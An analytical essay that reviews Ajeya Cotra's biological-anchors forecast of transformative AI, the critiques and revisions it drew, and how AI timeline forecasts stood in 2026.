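Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra specified the target as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

The forecast assumes that developers keep using 2020 methods and estimates the compute they would need from six comparisons with biology, called anchors. One of these, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that all nervous systems have performed, 10^41 FLOP. Another, the lifetime anchor, is the total for one human brain from birth to age 32, about 10^24 FLOP at Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10^28 FLOP, partly because engineered systems are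 usually less efficient than natural ones.

The other four anchors start from the computing power of the human brain and ask how much training a network with similar power would need:

```
training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples
```

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, such as three or four words of text. The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to work before its developers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Predicting the next word has a very short horizon, while running a research project might have a horizon of months. Epoch AI lists the weights that Cotra gave the anchors:

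| Anchor | Main assumption | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much compute as a human childhood, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds per example | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
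| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as natural evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | All six anchors are far too low | Not specified | 10% |

The first three rows add up to 30%, and half of the medium-horizon row brings the total to 45%. The halfway point is therefore a little above 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and Cotra's median was about 10^35.

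Removing the evolution anchor would lower that median only by a factor of about three, or roughly a year of projected growth. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved less weight than Cotra gave it, but that change alone hardly affects the date. A rerun of evolution matters mainly to the later part of the forecast, where it represents the possibility that all the methods needing less compute fail.

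For the second step, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. The largest runs of 2020 used around 10^23 FLOP, so the remaining twelve orders of magnitude would take about thirty years.

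Cotra's full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra expected the early probabilities to be too high, because of obstacles such as regulation, and the late ones to be too low, because researchers would probably find other methods by then.

### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, agreed with most of the criticisms of the forecast but still found it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks. The forecast also leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data and setting up environments. Cotra's calculation mostly shows when a shortage of compute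 will stop being a good reason to expect failure, whereas a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature.

On this basis Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. The 2060 figure relies on developers having plenty of compute by then and forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75% for that year, but not with any outside that range.

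The evolution anchor is the most cautious part of this case. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky argued that machine learning improves much faster than natural selection, and that even if human brains reason in some unique way, a rerun of natural history should produce it again. Cotra's method still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100 when it uses only the evolution anchor. This is consistent with Cotra's limits on how far computing prices will fall and algorithms will improve, which together make the anchor's computation only just affordable.

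This is a good answer to people who dismiss the forecast because nobody would build AI that way. But an even chance by 2100 is a weak upper bound. A firm bound would have to be based on an amount of compute that is almost certainly enough. 10^41 FLOP doesn't meet that standard, because the estimate ignores the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky and assumes that very simple models of neurons are sufficient.

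### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo thought Cotra's median was too high, and designed a thought experiment to show why. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers then have until the end of 2020 to use them. A project that really used 10^23 FLOP, like AlphaStar or the language model GPT-3, can now use 10^35. Kokotajlo describes five things they might try:

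- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. It learns to play all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, then learns to predict text, images and video and chats with billions of people.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters and trains on the world's text, audio and video. People then link many calls to the model into "bureaucracies" that split up tasks and check results. An evolutionary search breeds 50,000 of these bureaucracies for 50,000 generations.
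- **Crystal Nights** is a rerun of evolution in a planet-sized virtual world, with enough shortcuts to make it a million times more efficient than nature.
- **Skunkworks** designs technology by simulation. Each simulation gets a million times more compute, and an evolutionary search tries 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations.
- **Neuromorph** starts with a scan of a human brain and fills in the missing details at random. Simulating one such brain for a year takes about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

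Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one project in this hypothetical world would produce transformative AI by the end of 2020. He would have said 99% if he had not allowed for unknown problems and other people's views. Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP implies a chance of only 50%. According to Kokotajlo, someone who answers 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra did.

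The thought experiment makes a vague disagreement precise. Almost everyone accepts that some amount of compute would be enough, so the useful question is whether 10^35 FLOP would be. It also separates the effect of compute from that of later inventions, because the researchers in it have only the ideas of their time.

The descriptions cover each project's inputs in much more detail than its outputs. One reviewer pointed out that Skunkworks amounts to using more compute for engineering simulations, with no account of what anyone would invent. The bureaucracies would get fifty thousand generations, but nobody knows whether they would need fifty or fifty billion. GPT-3's training budget would already have been enough to run a smaller version with about 1,600 generations, and the reviewer asked why nobody had tried it. The budget for Amp(GPT-7) is also smaller than it looks, because at Kokotajlo's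 figure of six operations per parameter for each token, it allows only about one token per call.

Another commenter used the worm *C. elegans* as a test case for Neuromorph. Simulating its 302 neurons for a day, in 100 generations of 100 brains, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around three dollars. The commenter argued that if the method worked, someone should already have produced a convincing artificial worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify each neuron individually. The commenter still expected a human-sized version to produce gibberish, because the scan would leave many details unspecified and searching through all the possibilities would use up the budget.

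After these exchanges, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 90% to 80%, partly because language models might stop improving as much with scale. The criticism about outcomes applies least to the language model, because researchers had measured how prediction improves with compute, and most to Crystal Nights, the project closest to pure brute force, which had no such measurements to extrapolate from.

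### Whether biological totals tell us anything

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, criticized the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that evolution, brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to how much another will need. He also thought someone would find a better way to build AI, which would make the calculation irrelevant. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did because, if the current approach would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find another.

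GPT-4 illustrates the first point, since by Cotra's figures the world's nematodes match its training compute within seconds but produce nothing like it. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph found another problem, which Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient the machine learning of 2020 was than a brain, and settled on a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. The evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

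The forecast subtracts algorithmic progress made after 2020, so if the estimate describes the algorithms of some other year, the subtraction starts from the wrong year. Twenty years of progress is a factor of about 250 at Cotra's assumed rate, but more than three billion at threefold a year.

Karnofsky's reading avoids part of the objection, because a bound needs only one method that works. The objection is weakest against a faithful rerun of evolution, which would use the same method as nature. But the shortcuts needed to make a rerun feasible weaken this reply.

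In early 2026, Alexander saw no change of method big enough to vindicate Yudkowsky's prediction of a new approach. Progress had stayed fairly smooth, and effective compute had remained a useful measure of it. Alexander still gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI before 2050. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that Yudkowsky's point about method stands, because estimating the required compute was the hard part and Cotra got it badly wrong. It is too early to say that Cotra's estimate was badly wrong if this refers to the figure of 10^35 FLOP, which nobody has been able to test.

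### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander reviewed the forecast in full in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Cotra correctly expected that AI would improve mainly through scale and that companies would spend enormous sums on data centres. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Physical compute for the largest runs also grew about 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

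It is less clear what total growth rate to compare this with. Alexander says Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute, but that is also his figure for the actual growth in physical compute, so one of them may be a slip. Cotra's long-run assumptions multiply to 2.5. A simple calculation shows how much each error matters, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and ending at 10^35:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Date reached |
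|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run assumptions | 2.5-fold | 2050 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.8-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

On these figures, the two errors mattered almost equally, although Alexander mostly blames the second. Cotra had separately allowed for a fast rise in spending up to 2025, which the long-run rates leave out, so the calculation probably overstates the error in physical compute.

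Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the forecast. The estimate came mainly from one study, in which the compute needed to match the image network AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark but not at transformative AI. Alexander thinks Cotra should have adjusted the rate upward instead, since easy tasks have less room left for improvement than tasks at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three later estimates for language models, all between about threefold and fourfold a year.

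Hobbhahn had guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster. He also criticised Cotra for treating the main growth rates as single numbers without uncertainty ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The blogger nostalgebraist also noticed that an elaborate model depended on one or two rough inputs, though he was more concerned about Moore's law.

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a later model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and predicted full automation of the economy in around 2040. Alexander relies on a report card on this model by John Crox. It appears to be *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which moves the date to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to better growth rates, but in the update those alone bring the date forward only to late 2034. The rest comes from a lower estimate of the compute required with 2022 algorithms,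 which falls from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The lower requirement is based on existing AI systems rather than biology. It starts from a guess that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then adds Davidson's judgement of how much more compute would be needed to reach 100%. In the update's aggressive scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which now looks wrong.

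Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, had already moved the median forecast from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. This was mainly because Cotra, who had originally imagined a system that could do almost all remote work, now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon deliver the rest. Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short training horizons more plausible.

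### A late date is not a success for brute force

In these forecasts, cutting the compute an algorithm needs to a third counts the same as tripling the number of chips. That makes sense for predicting when AI will reach a given level, but only the extra chips are brute force. If Cotra's date was too late because algorithms improved faster than expected, the error is evidence for the importance of human ingenuity at least as much as for that of scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan likewise credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

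Current systems are also well short of most of the anchors. The largest runs of 2026 use roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold to sixfold a year since 2020, those runs are equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the lifetime anchor but less than the median for the short-horizon anchor. The economy is not doubling every two and a half years despite runs of this size, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low.

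Alexander considers an anchor with a horizon of seconds already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and still falls short of general intelligence. But the length of task a model can finish differs from the length of the examples it needs in training. Karnofsky had earlier described a model that learns to write one good next sentence and can then produce a whole essay by repeating that step. If models trained mostly on short examples can do a day's work, long training horizons seem less necessary, and the anchors that require less compute seem more plausible.

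If transformative AI arrived in 2032 and physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year until then, the largest training run would use around 10^30 FLOP. Cotra's date would be eighteen years too late, but it would still be unknown whether the methods of 2020 could have succeeded with 10^35 FLOP, or a search like evolution with 10^41 FLOP.

### Forecasts in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that compute-based models and prediction markets now centre on the 2030s. Surveys of AI researchers give later dates, although these have moved closer too. The forecasts below have different targets, so their dates are only loosely comparable.

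| Forecast | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Full automation of the economy | About 2040 |
| Update of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy | About 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

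The two survey questions describe similar abilities, but the answers are 69 years apart, so wording and assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI must explain a lot of the difference. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has almost no forecasts whose outcomes are known, which makes it hard to tell which methods are reliable. Forecasts from several methods have moved towards earlier dates together, which is some evidence that the shift is real. The evidence would be stronger if the forecasters were not all reacting to the same few AI systems.

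Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding as 2029, while his co-author Eli puts it in the early 2030s. They expect superintelligence one or two years later. Forecasters now extrapolate from what existing systems can do and almost never consider the compute used by evolution. Their largest remaining disagreement is about how much AI will speed up its own development.

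### Brute force among the four pathways

Genewein and colleagues start where most of these forecasts stop, with AI at the level of a typical person, and describe four ways it could develop into superintelligence:

| Pathway | What is hardest to predict |
|---|---|
| More compute, larger models and more data | How much ability the extra scale will buy |
| A new kind of algorithm | When someone will find one, and what new obstacles it will have |
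| Many AI agents working as a group | What abilities a large group will have that its members lack |
| AI that improves AI | Whether progress will accelerate sharply or soon slow down |

Brute-force search belongs to the first of the four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which more compute allows more search. They expect progress even on this pathway to depend on making the search more efficient, and they warn that high-quality human text may run out later this decade. They treat AIXI as the theoretical limit that all four pathways approach, rather than as a pathway itself.

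The four pathways can operate at the same time and strengthen one another. Only scaling has a past record that forecasters can fit a model to. Forecasts that place superintelligence within a year or two of automated coding depend on AI improving AI, which has no precedent.
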